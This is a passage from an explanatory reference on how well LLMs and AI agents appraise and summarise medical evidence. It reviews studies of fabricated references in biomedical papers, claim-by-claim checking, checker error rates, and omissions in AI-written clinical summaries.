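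*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a more favourable result for GPT-5. It covers 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models answered detailed questions about each paper's methods, findings and strength of evidence. The researchers added each model's answers to the experts' and checked whether overall agreement fell. Agreement did not fall significantly with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Two Gemini 2.5 models too readily judged that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

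This method makes it fairly easy for a model to pass. Three experts and one model form six pairs, three of which contain only experts, so a poor model would lower the average only partly. The experts also disagreed quite often. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but their agreement was only 0.34 on a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

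The models' most persistent weaknesses were in judging methods and spotting contradictions within a paper, both of which matter when reviewers decide how far to trust a study. Only one person had answered some of the questions testing these skills, so the researchers couldn't tell whether experts would have made fewer mistakes. Each model also read only one paper at a time, so the researchers didn't test whether the models could reconcile papers that disagreed.

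### Agents that look for the evidence themselves

Many current AI systems search for studies and then write a conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave such systems questions from 268 recent Cochrane reviews and blocked access to the reviews. They split each conclusion into single facts and used an LLM to compare these with the review. The F1 score combines the share of the system's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the system included. The reviewers' conclusions scored 0.95 out of 1. The best of the original eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411.

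Those scores also drop when an agent never finds a study. But the team closely read 20 records of agents' work and found problems with combining the evidence in 18 and with finding or selecting sources in six. Agents overstated the certainty of evidence that the reviewers had called very uncertain, and sometimes gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, did better, scoring 0.522, but it had access to the Cochrane reviews. Even so, 50.8% of its conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review, compared with 56.3% for Google's AI Overviews. These rates are per conclusion, and a conclusion can contain dozens of facts. Facts are also hard to judge. Two doctors who labelled a sample as supported, contradicted or neither agreed only 69% of the time, and the LLM agreed with them about as often.

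*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, November 2026) measured separately whether AI agents got the direction of an effect right and whether they expressed the right amount of certainty. Gumus gave four open models 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, along with tools for searching the medical literature. The agents found the relevant review in most runs. They got the direction wrong in only 3% to 7% of runs, but their wording did not match the certainty of the evidence in 19% to 33%, usually because it was too strong. For example, an answer might state that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when low-certainty evidence called for "may make".

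In 92% of the runs with mismatched wording, the answer also named an acceptable GRADE rating. A careful reader could therefore notice the conflict, but someone who reads only the main conclusion would be too confident in it. Mismatched wording was most common for low-certainty evidence, at 48% of runs, and much rarer for very low-certainty evidence, at 5%.

When Gumus hid the reviews and the agents had to rely on other sources, the errors tended to go the other way. Of 17 failed answers in a sample, ten gave a lower certainty than the reviewers had, and two overstated the evidence. These results are provisional, because Gumus wrote the marking criteria alone, LLMs did the marking, and doctors have not yet checked the criteria or the marking. It is also unclear whether a plain statement of "little or no difference" should count as an error.

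## References that do not exist or do not support the claim

A doctor who doubts a sentence in a summary can look up its reference, but this helps only if the cited paper exists and supports the sentence. Software is fast enough to check whether the papers cited in tens of millions of references exist. Checking support requires comparing the sentence with the paper's text, and the tools that do this make mistakes.

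### How the Lancet audit worked

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter on references to publications that don't exist. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, looked for them in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers. Their system worked in five steps:

1. It extracted 125.6 million references from 2.47 million papers dated between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026.
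2. It kept the 97.1 million references (77%) that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each paper it lists.
3. It looked up each number and compared the details on record with those in the reference.
4. Where the two didn't match, it filtered out formatting faults, and an LLM (Claude 3.5 Haiku) set aside references that looked careless rather than invented.
5. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

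The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four databases contained it. If the paper was real but the number belonged to a different paper, they called it a reference error. The letter gives "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" as an example of mere carelessness. That title is probably a shortened version of a real one about people with intellectual disabilities.

The system labelled 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives the first number as 4,406, which is a misprint.) Three reviewers checked 500 entries in a masked test and put the system's precision, the share of references labelled as fabricated that really are, at 91%. If that holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 are not fabricated. The test did not measure how many fabricated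 references the system missed.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but 246 had three or more. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

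Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. That is worrying because many doctors read reviews instead of the original studies. If the rate is per paper, though, part of the gap may arise because reviews usually cite more references and so have more chances to include a fabricated one.

The audit could not show where the invented references came from. LLMs are the obvious explanation, since the sharpest rise in such references began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. But paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and ordinary misconduct can also produce them.

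Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland (2026), where one of the co-authors works. That leaves about 45 papers on which a publisher had acted.

### One paper in 277, one reference in 24,000

The same audit also supports a much less alarming figure of about one fabricated reference in 24,000 (4,046 of 97.1 million). Both figures are correct. They differ because they use different units and cover different periods, and because fabricated references cluster.

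Each paper had about 39 references that the system could check (97.1 million ÷ 2.47 million). One fabricated reference in 24,000 therefore means one for every 611 papers or so:

24,000 ÷ 39.3 ≈ 611

Some papers contain several. The 4,046 fabricated references are in 2,810 papers, an average of 1.44 each, so fewer papers are affected than if every paper had only one:

611 × 1.44 ≈ 880

The average over the three years was one paper in 880. By early 2026 the rate was about three times that, at one in 277.

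The letter also reports 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers for early 2026. This must count fabricated references rather than papers containing them, because one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000. At 39 checked references per paper, about one reference in 6,900 was fabricated. So even in the worst period, a doctor who looks up a single reference in a published paper is very unlikely to find a fabricated one, but an editor who publishes 1,000 papers a year should expect three or four to contain at least one.

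These rates apply to published papers, after authors, editors and peer reviewers have had a chance to remove errors, so they don't measure how often LLMs invent references. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 30% to 69% of LLM-generated biomedical references were fabricated.

### A much higher estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that nonexistent papers made up 0.27% of references in PubMed Central by August 2025. That is about one in 370, roughly 20 times the rate that the *Lancet* figures imply for late 2025.

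Researchers examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three sites for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The sites were arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). They searched for each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. An LLM then removed references to non-academic work and cleaned up garbled titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A search of Google Scholar reduced it further.

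Some references had failed to match even before LLMs, because of typing errors or obscure sources, and their share was fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that share as a baseline and attributed the later increase to LLMs, without trying to decide which of the unmatched references were fabricated. For example, if 0.50% of references had no match in 2022 and 0.77% had none in 2025, they would attribute the difference, 0.27% of references, to LLMs.

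| Source | Estimated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The paper's main estimate is 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across the four sources, based on the assumption that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

The two studies probably differ mainly because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, excluding 28.5 million without one. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so the audit could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried the identifier of a real paper. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suggested that publishers' software often adds identifiers by matching a reference to the nearest real title. Fabricated references that match nothing would have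 no identifier and would be excluded. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and reports, but even a small share of fabricated papers among them would greatly increase the total number of fabricated references.

Zhao and colleagues' method can overestimate hallucinations because it attributes the whole increase to LLMs. If researchers also began to cite more very recent papers that databases had not yet listed, those would count as hallucinations. The attribution to LLMs has some support, since the estimated rate was higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing (a correlation of 0.44). The method also misses some errors because it checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. The *Lancet* figure is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but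 it is a statistical estimate and can't show that any particular reference is fake.

Both studies found the steepest rise from mid-2024, and both found fabricated references spread across many papers, with few in each. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 1.43 percentage points, compared with 0.018 points for papers in which at least half had no match.

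### Why reviewers and databases miss them

Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Publication in a respected journal is a limited safeguard. The most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates and the least influential tenth had higher rates, but among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

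The names on a fabricated reference can make it more convincing. Many do not match anyone with a publication record, but when Zhao and colleagues could match a name to a real researcher, that person had published on average 68.8% more papers than researchers named on comparable real references. A peer reviewer who sees a familiar expert, a plausible title and a recent date has little reason to look further.

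Finding the title in Google Scholar may not show that a reference is real either, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Their method has the same weakness. It accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied would be accepted too.

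Some patterns can help identify fabricated references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 citations from ten LLMs. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request them, so all the fabrication occurred when prompts asked for references. When at least three models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Fabricated citations tended to list fewer authors than real ones, with an average of 1.81. A classifier that used only the citation's text rated a fabricated citation as more likely to be fake than a real one about 83% of the time, even for a model it had not been trained on.

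Keeping only the citations that several models produce would be a risky way to choose studies for a health summary. The models' citations probably overlap more on famous papers, so this filter would tend to remove small, obscure trials, which chatbots already omit more often than large ones.

### Criticism of the audit, and the dispute over retraction

Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* findings were serious but that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods. The result depends on an AI-assisted system, so she wanted to know more about how the team had designed it, validated it and corrected its errors. Her criticism is fair because the reviewers who tested the system sometimes disagreed about what counted as fabricated (kappa 0.71), and readers need the details to judge the borderline cases.

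Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it counts every reference equally. A fabricated reference that is the only support for a drug dose could do much more harm than one for the statement that diabetes is common. Hosseini considers inaccurate or selective citation of real papers a bigger problem.

Experts also disagree about whether a journal's response should depend on how much the reference matters. In a commentary published with the letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for the whole paper and the threat of retraction might make them check. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, said the decision should depend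 on how much the results rely on the citation. Topaz took a similar view and suggested corrections for papers with one or two incidental fabrications, many of which are probably honest mistakes.

Resnik and Topaz have the stronger case when a paper reports new data. Suppose a sound trial with 500 patients has one fabricated reference in its introduction. The reference does not affect the patients' results, but retraction would probably remove the trial from future meta-analyses, so a rule meant to punish hallucinations would cause an omission. The argument for retraction is much stronger for a review article, because its conclusions depend on the papers it cites.

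Publishers' policies on fabricated references vary. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it does not automatically treat them as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. If a manuscript has suspect references, Taylor & Francis returns it to its authors, and usually rejects it if there are more than a few such references or if they seriously undermine the paper. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen already published papers. They also want databases to attach warnings to affected papers.

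### Have fabricated references reached guidelines?

Topaz said in a statement reported by HealthDay (2026) that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform care. The statement did not include a count. Fabricated references have also turned up in government health documents, but no study appears to have traced one through a review and a guideline to a changed treatment recommendation.

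Researchers have measured this kind of spread for retracted trials. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. The team recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. They adjusted the results for several analyses coming from the same review:

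| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses with 10 studies as for those with 20 or more. The team also identified 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted, and found that 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews. The guidelines' recommendations were not necessarily wrong, since panels also consider other evidence. The team also defined guidelines broadly, including position statements.

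Clinical guidelines sometimes cite retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines* (Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer) compared the reference lists of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retracted publications. It found 179 guidelines that cited papers up to five years after retraction, and 107 that cited papers retracted more than five years earlier. In a sample of 42 such citations, two expressed doubts about the retracted study and none mentioned the retraction. No retraction notice could be found for four of the 42, so the counts are not exact.

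In one respect, fabricated references will probably be harder to stop than citations of retracted papers, because they have no public notice that an author could find. Retracted papers usually have such a notice, and guideline authors still missed them.

But a fabricated trial, unlike a retracted one, has no data to pool. A reviewer who follows the usual method has to obtain each paper before extracting its results, and would discover then that the fabricated one doesn't exist. Fabricated references are therefore more likely to spread through text that authors copy without opening the source, such as background sections and informal reviews. They could still affect a guideline, since most of the retracted papers in the sample were cited as background or as support for claims and recommendations.

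### Real papers that do not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A reference list often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably.

Suppose a summary cites a trial for the claim that a drug prevents strokes in adults over 80. The paper may not exist, or it may be about heart attacks instead. It may also support the claim but be a 1994 trial of 40 people, which is too little evidence to justify a prescription. The audits by Topaz and Zhao would detect only the nonexistent paper.

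Unsupported claims are probably more common than fabricated references in current systems. In the test with headache specialists, Anthropic's Sonnet lost no points for fabricated references but lost points for misinterpreting the literature. SourceCheckup tests whether the sources cited by LLMs support their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, its results showed that valid links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents.

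### Checking a text claim by claim

Software that checks whether a source supports a claim usually works in three steps. The example here is the invented migraine review from the start of this reference, which found that the tablet prevented two migraine days a month compared with placebo, and that 4% of people on the tablet and 1% on placebo had liver damage. A summary cites the review for this sentence: "The tablet prevented two migraine days a month in adults and was well tolerated."

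An LLM **splits the sentence into claims** that a checker can judge separately: the tablet prevented two migraine days a month, the patients were adults, and the tablet was well tolerated. Without this step, a checker might approve the whole sentence because most of it is right. But splitting can remove context. The sentence already lacked the comparison with placebo, and a claim about "the tablet" means little if the checker no longer knows which tablet it refers to.

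To retrieve the relevant text, the software cuts the source into passages and selects those most likely to bear on each claim. A common method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives more weight to rare words. It works well for a term like "migraine days", but if the claim says only "well tolerated", it may miss a passage on "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage).

Another LLM, often called the judge, checks whether the selected passages support each claim. It should find support for the first two claims and reject the third. If the retrieval step missed the passage on liver damage, the judge may report that the passages neither support nor contradict the third claim. It might also approve that claim if another passage mentions that few patients dropped out.

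*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking each fact separately because retrieval alone leaves hallucinations in long answers and makes individual facts hard to trace. A reader can also see which claim failed and why, which is more useful than a single score for the whole summary.

Claim checking tests only the claims in the generated text, so it does not detect omissions. Without the words "and was well tolerated", this summary would pass despite omitting the liver damage.

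### Right answers without visible support

In September 2026, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, which tested this method on risk-of-bias ratings for 97 trials from a Cochrane review on preventing mental disorders in poorer countries. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 answered the standard questions about each trial, such as whether patients were assigned at random, and explained their answers.

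The checker split each trial report into 1,400-character passages and used BM25 to select the five that best matched the question, answer and explanation. GPT-5 then used these passages to judge each answer, labelling it as supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope, and quoted the text it based the label on.

It found support for only 60% to 65% of the answers. GPT-5 did best, with 64.3%, and the remaining 35.7% is what the paper calls its strict hallucination rate. Yet the models often agreed with the human reviewers. When the researchers reduced the options to two, GPT-5's overall rating matched the reviewers' for every trial, although the checker found support for only about 63% of those ratings. (The paper's abstract gives two-way accuracy of 90% to 98% across all areas, but its results table includes figures as low as 78%.)

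A model can give a correct answer that the trial report doesn't support, either by guessing well or by relying on what is typical of such trials. This matters to reviewers because they can't defend a rating to a guideline panel if nothing in the report justifies it.

But the 35.7% is not a measure of how many answers GPT-5 made up. The judge saw at most 7,000 characters of each report per question. Measured support rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three to five, and it might have risen further if they had tested more. Some correct answers may also be impossible to support with a quotation. If a trial report omits how researchers concealed the next patient's assignment, the right answer is "no information", and no passage will confirm it.

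The results also depended on which model judged the answers. As judge, GPT-3.5 found less support than GPT-5 did and labelled many more answers as out of scope. In the main test, GPT-5 also judged its own answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single LLM judge may be biased, but they did not report checking its verdicts against human ones. GPT-3.5's answers scored within a few points of GPT-5's, although GPT-5 is far more capable, so the score may depend heavily on the judge and on how clearly the trials were reported.

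Measured support reflects the quality of the answers to some extent. With GPT-5's reasoning reduced to a minimum, measured support for its answers fell from 65.5% to 55.9%, and two-way accuracy from 89.5% to 77.7%.

### A panel of five checkers

Using several models as judges is one way to reduce the errors of any single model. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to summaries of prostate cancer abstracts. Some of the authors work for the drug company Pfizer, and others for the software company Digital Science. Ten LLMs wrote the summaries. Five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then extracted the facts and voted on whether the original title and abstract supported each one.

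A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five rejected it. By that standard, 9.6% of the individual facts in the scientific summaries were hallucinations (95% CI 6.5% to 12.7%).

The study also reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by people. This is weak evidence that people hallucinate four times as often, because the human-written summaries covered different papers and had a different purpose. Stenzl and colleagues think the writers added background to help lay readers. The panel compared the summaries only with titles and abstracts, so it would also have rejected accurate details taken from the body of a paper.

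Human experts reviewed a sample of 631 facts. The panel's verdicts agreed fairly well with theirs (kappa 0.67) when the panel accepted a fact only if four of the five models did. Agreement was lower among the experts themselves (0.43) and among the individual models (0.40). Combining votes seems to help, though the human verdicts are an uncertain standard. The experts could not judge 13% of the facts, and the researchers counted "partly ok" as correct.

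They also tested the checkers with facts deliberately altered using GPT-4o. The panel rejected most outright contradictions but was more likely to accept subtle changes. This weakness is important for health summaries, where an error can be as subtle as a missing "may".

### What a good checker gets wrong

A checker can be quite accurate and still be wrong about half of the claims it flags. Suppose a summary contains 200 claims, of which 10 (5%) are unsupported. A checker with a sensitivity of 90% would flag 9 of those 10. If its specificity is 95%, it would also wrongly flag about 10 of the 190 supported claims.

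| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Supported claims | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| Total | 18.5 | 181.5 | 200 |

The checker catches 9 of the 10 unsupported claims but also wrongly flags 9 or 10 supported ones. Supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces about as many false flags as correct ones.

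At five minutes per claim, this checker would still cut a reviewer's work from almost 17 hours for all 200 claims to about an hour and a half for the 18 or 19 flagged ones. The reviewer would miss one unsupported claim. Letting software delete the flagged claims automatically would be a mistake, because it would remove nine or ten supported claims along with the nine unsupported ones, and some of the supported claims might be warnings about harm.

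As summaries improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the checker's flags. If only 1% of the 200 claims are unsupported, the same checker catches on average 1.8 of the 2 unsupported claims and raises 9.9 false alarms, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. Reviewers may stop taking flags seriously if they find that most are false.

The errors also distort published hallucination rates. In the example, the checker flags 18.5 of 200 claims, or 9.25%, although the true rate is 5%. Researchers who know the checker's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

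true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05

GPT-5's rate of 35.7% in Liang and colleagues' study would hardly change after correction if the judge had the sensitivity and specificity in this example. If the judge had the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 80%, the true rate would be about 22%. We cannot know which figure is closer to the truth without comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

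The *Lancet* audit needed so many filters because of the same arithmetic. Among 97.1 million references, a checker with a specificity of 99.9% would raise about 97,000 false alarms, 24 times the number of fabricated references the audit reported. Topaz and colleagues reduced the false alarms to an estimated 360 by filtering repeatedly. But each filter could also discard fabricated references, and without a measure of recall, we don't know how many were lost.

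## Counting and finding omissions in clinical records

Checking a summary claim by claim doesn't reveal omissions, so a search for them has to start from the source. Researchers have done this mostly with summaries of patient records, and most software for detecting omissions is also designed for such summaries. This work is the closest evidence on how to find omissions in research summaries.

Omissions are easier to find and count in summaries of a patient's record than in summaries of the research literature, because the record is a fixed set of documents that a reviewer can, in principle, read in full.

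### Checking notes in both directions

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check notes based on 25 mock GP consultations. The team ran 18 experiments on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, varying the prompts and workflows, and collected 450 notes.

Two doctors compared each note with the transcript of the consultation. They counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

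| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

(The last two rows are the totals divided by 450.)

The two percentages have different denominators, so they understate the gap. The omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, much of which no doctor would write down, so the share of clinically relevant sentences that the notes omitted must be higher than 3.45%. But a patient may take several sentences to describe one symptom, so 3.8 omitted sentences may contain fewer than 3.8 facts.

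Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care, because a larger share of them were major. This holds when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so omissions may well have been the greater danger overall.

The team also graded the possible harm from major errors on a five-level scale inspired by medical device certification. The scale runs from "minor", such as inconvenience to one patient, to "catastrophic", such as several deaths. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that lists the next steps for colleagues and the patient. Over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem.

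### What prompt changes did

Some changes to the prompt greatly reduced errors. One revision told the model to include important negative findings (such as "no fever"), keep quantities and list each drug with its dose. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Several rounds of changes reduced major omissions from 61 to none in another format, designed for health record software.

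Having the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing each note made the results much worse, though the change sounds sensible. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. Perhaps the extra step added another point at which facts could be lost or distorted.

The best results probably overstate performance slightly, because the team revised its prompts and measured the improvement on the same 25 consultations. The overall rates probably understate it, because they combine all 18 experiments, including designs the team rejected and one that started from a deliberately faulty note. They therefore don't describe any single system.

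Asgari and colleagues list all seven authors as working for Tortus AI, a London company whose product supplied the first prompts. They describe the best versions as making fewer errors than people. The human figures, one error and four omissions per note, come from an earlier study with different reviewers, so this comparison is weaker than the counts themselves.

### From 3% to 47%

Other researchers have reported omission rates more than ten times as high. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4 on 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. GPT-4 omitted relevant information from 47% of the summaries and hallucinated in 42%.

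Most of the apparent gap arises because Williams and colleagues counted summaries with at least one omission, while Asgari and colleagues counted omitted sentences. The notes in the Asgari study averaged 3.8 omitted sentences each, so most of them probably had at least one omission, and the rate per note could easily be higher than 47%.

The two studies also differ on which error is worse. An emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors in the San Francisco study for potential harm, from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so most errors of either kind were trivial. Two omissions could have led to permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke team, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The most dangerous error was a hallucination, in which the model attributed a migraine patient's symptoms to a probable stroke. But 15 of the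 48 hallucinations, including that one, filled gaps where the hospital had removed details to protect privacy. Records in normal use would not have those gaps, so the study probably overstates hallucinations.

Few studies look at harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies on medical summarisation, only one of which analysed risks to patients.

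### Notes the software never processed

In the studies above, the model received the whole source. Hospital software often has to select from hundreds of notes first, and the summary can't include anything left out at that step, just as a review can't include a trial that its literature search missed.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries generated by a tool from Epic, a health record software company. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. The physicians commented on whatever they happened to notice, so these counts are not error rates. Comments of this kind probably undercount omissions, which are harder to notice.

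Some of the missing facts were in notes that the tool had summarised. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. In other cases, the tool could not process the relevant notes because its 2023 version of GPT-4 had a limit of 8,192 tokens, the units in which models process text. One physician could fit only two notes within that limit.

Current models can handle far more text, but a larger study from 2026 suggests that unused notes are still a problem. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on another Epic tool, used in seven hospitals. The tool's 706 summaries drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The share of information omitted may be lower than 94%, because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next and many notes are routine. But changing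 the prompt can't recover facts that appear only in notes the model never received.

The same study reports many more invented details than the Tortus study. Its automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of information and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about seven per summary, whereas Asgari and colleagues' doctors found fewer than one per note in the Tortus study. Real hospital records are harder to summarise than a short mock consultation, but the detector may also account for some of the difference. Physicians checked 295 units from only five summaries and disagreed with the detector on about nine. If all nine were false alarms, and the detector had the same error rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9%.

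The tool regenerated summaries in 385 cases, and the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of them. A clinician who checks one draft for omissions therefore can't assume that the next draft has the same ones.

### Learning what matters from old summaries

Hospitals have no model summary to compare with a new patient's draft, but they do have years of summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs existed. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used these to predict what a clinician would include. The Stanford team's system works in four steps:

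1. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital stays with the clinicians' summaries. It labelled 5.9% of the sentences as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated.
2. A much smaller model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content, given the rest of the record.
3. For a new patient, that model ranks every sentence in the notes, and the software keeps the top 100.
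4. An LLM checks whether the draft summary covers each of the 100. The software lists those that are missing, most important first.

The team tested OmitEHR on summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted for 25 hospital stays. They compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each system without knowing which system each came from.

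| | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Stays with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR was also cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, because the LLM has to check only 100 sentences however long the record is.

The headline figure of 5.6 includes omissions that only one of the two clinicians confirmed. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's candidates, but the other rejected 70 of those. Excluding the disputed candidates halves the number of omissions but widens OmitEHR's lead over the LLM pipeline.

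The absolute numbers may also be too high. Each candidate came with an LLM-written explanation of its context, which could have swayed the clinicians. The researchers also included no decoys, such as trivial sentences, to test how readily the clinicians would confirm a candidate. Both systems were evaluated under the same conditions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score.

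The test measured how many of the listed omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the system missed. Measuring that would have required clinicians to review about 580 sentences per stay, which the team did not have the resources to do. An indirect measure suggests that the system misses many omissions. On average, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had linked to the clinician's summary. OmitEHR never checks the other linked sentences against the draft, although some of them repeat facts already in the top 100.

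Clinicians' summaries are also imperfect examples to learn from. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* reports that, across 100 hospital stays, LLM-written summaries had more omissions than physicians' did, but neither kind was consistently perfect. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers preferred the AI version in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician-written summary had a significant omission. If clinicians routinely leave out something important, OmitEHR will learn to rank it low.

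### Conformal risk control

A list of possible omissions is more useful if the reader knows how much it is likely to miss. In *CARE* (June 2026), Bedi, Lin and colleagues proposed a method that flags doubtful sentences for a clinician to review and sets its thresholds to keep the average loss from missed errors below a chosen level.

CARE uses a method called conformal risk control for hallucinations. GPT-5-mini judges five times whether the source supports each sentence in a summary. Each verdict counts as 1 (supported), 0.5 (partly supported) or 0 (unsupported), and the average is the sentence's score. CARE flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more hallucinations but gives the clinician more sentences to check.

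To choose the threshold, the researchers need a set of documents with the hallucinations already labelled. Each document has a loss between 0 and 1 at each threshold. CARE sets the loss to 1 if it fails to flag at least one hallucination in the summary, and to 0 otherwise. If *n* is the number of labelled documents and *R* is their average loss, the method picks the lowest threshold for which:

(*n* × *R* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target

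The extra 1 stands for the next document, which nobody has labelled. The formula assumes the worst, a loss of 1. With 100 labelled documents and a target of 10%:

(100 × *R* + 1) ÷ 101 ≤ 0.10

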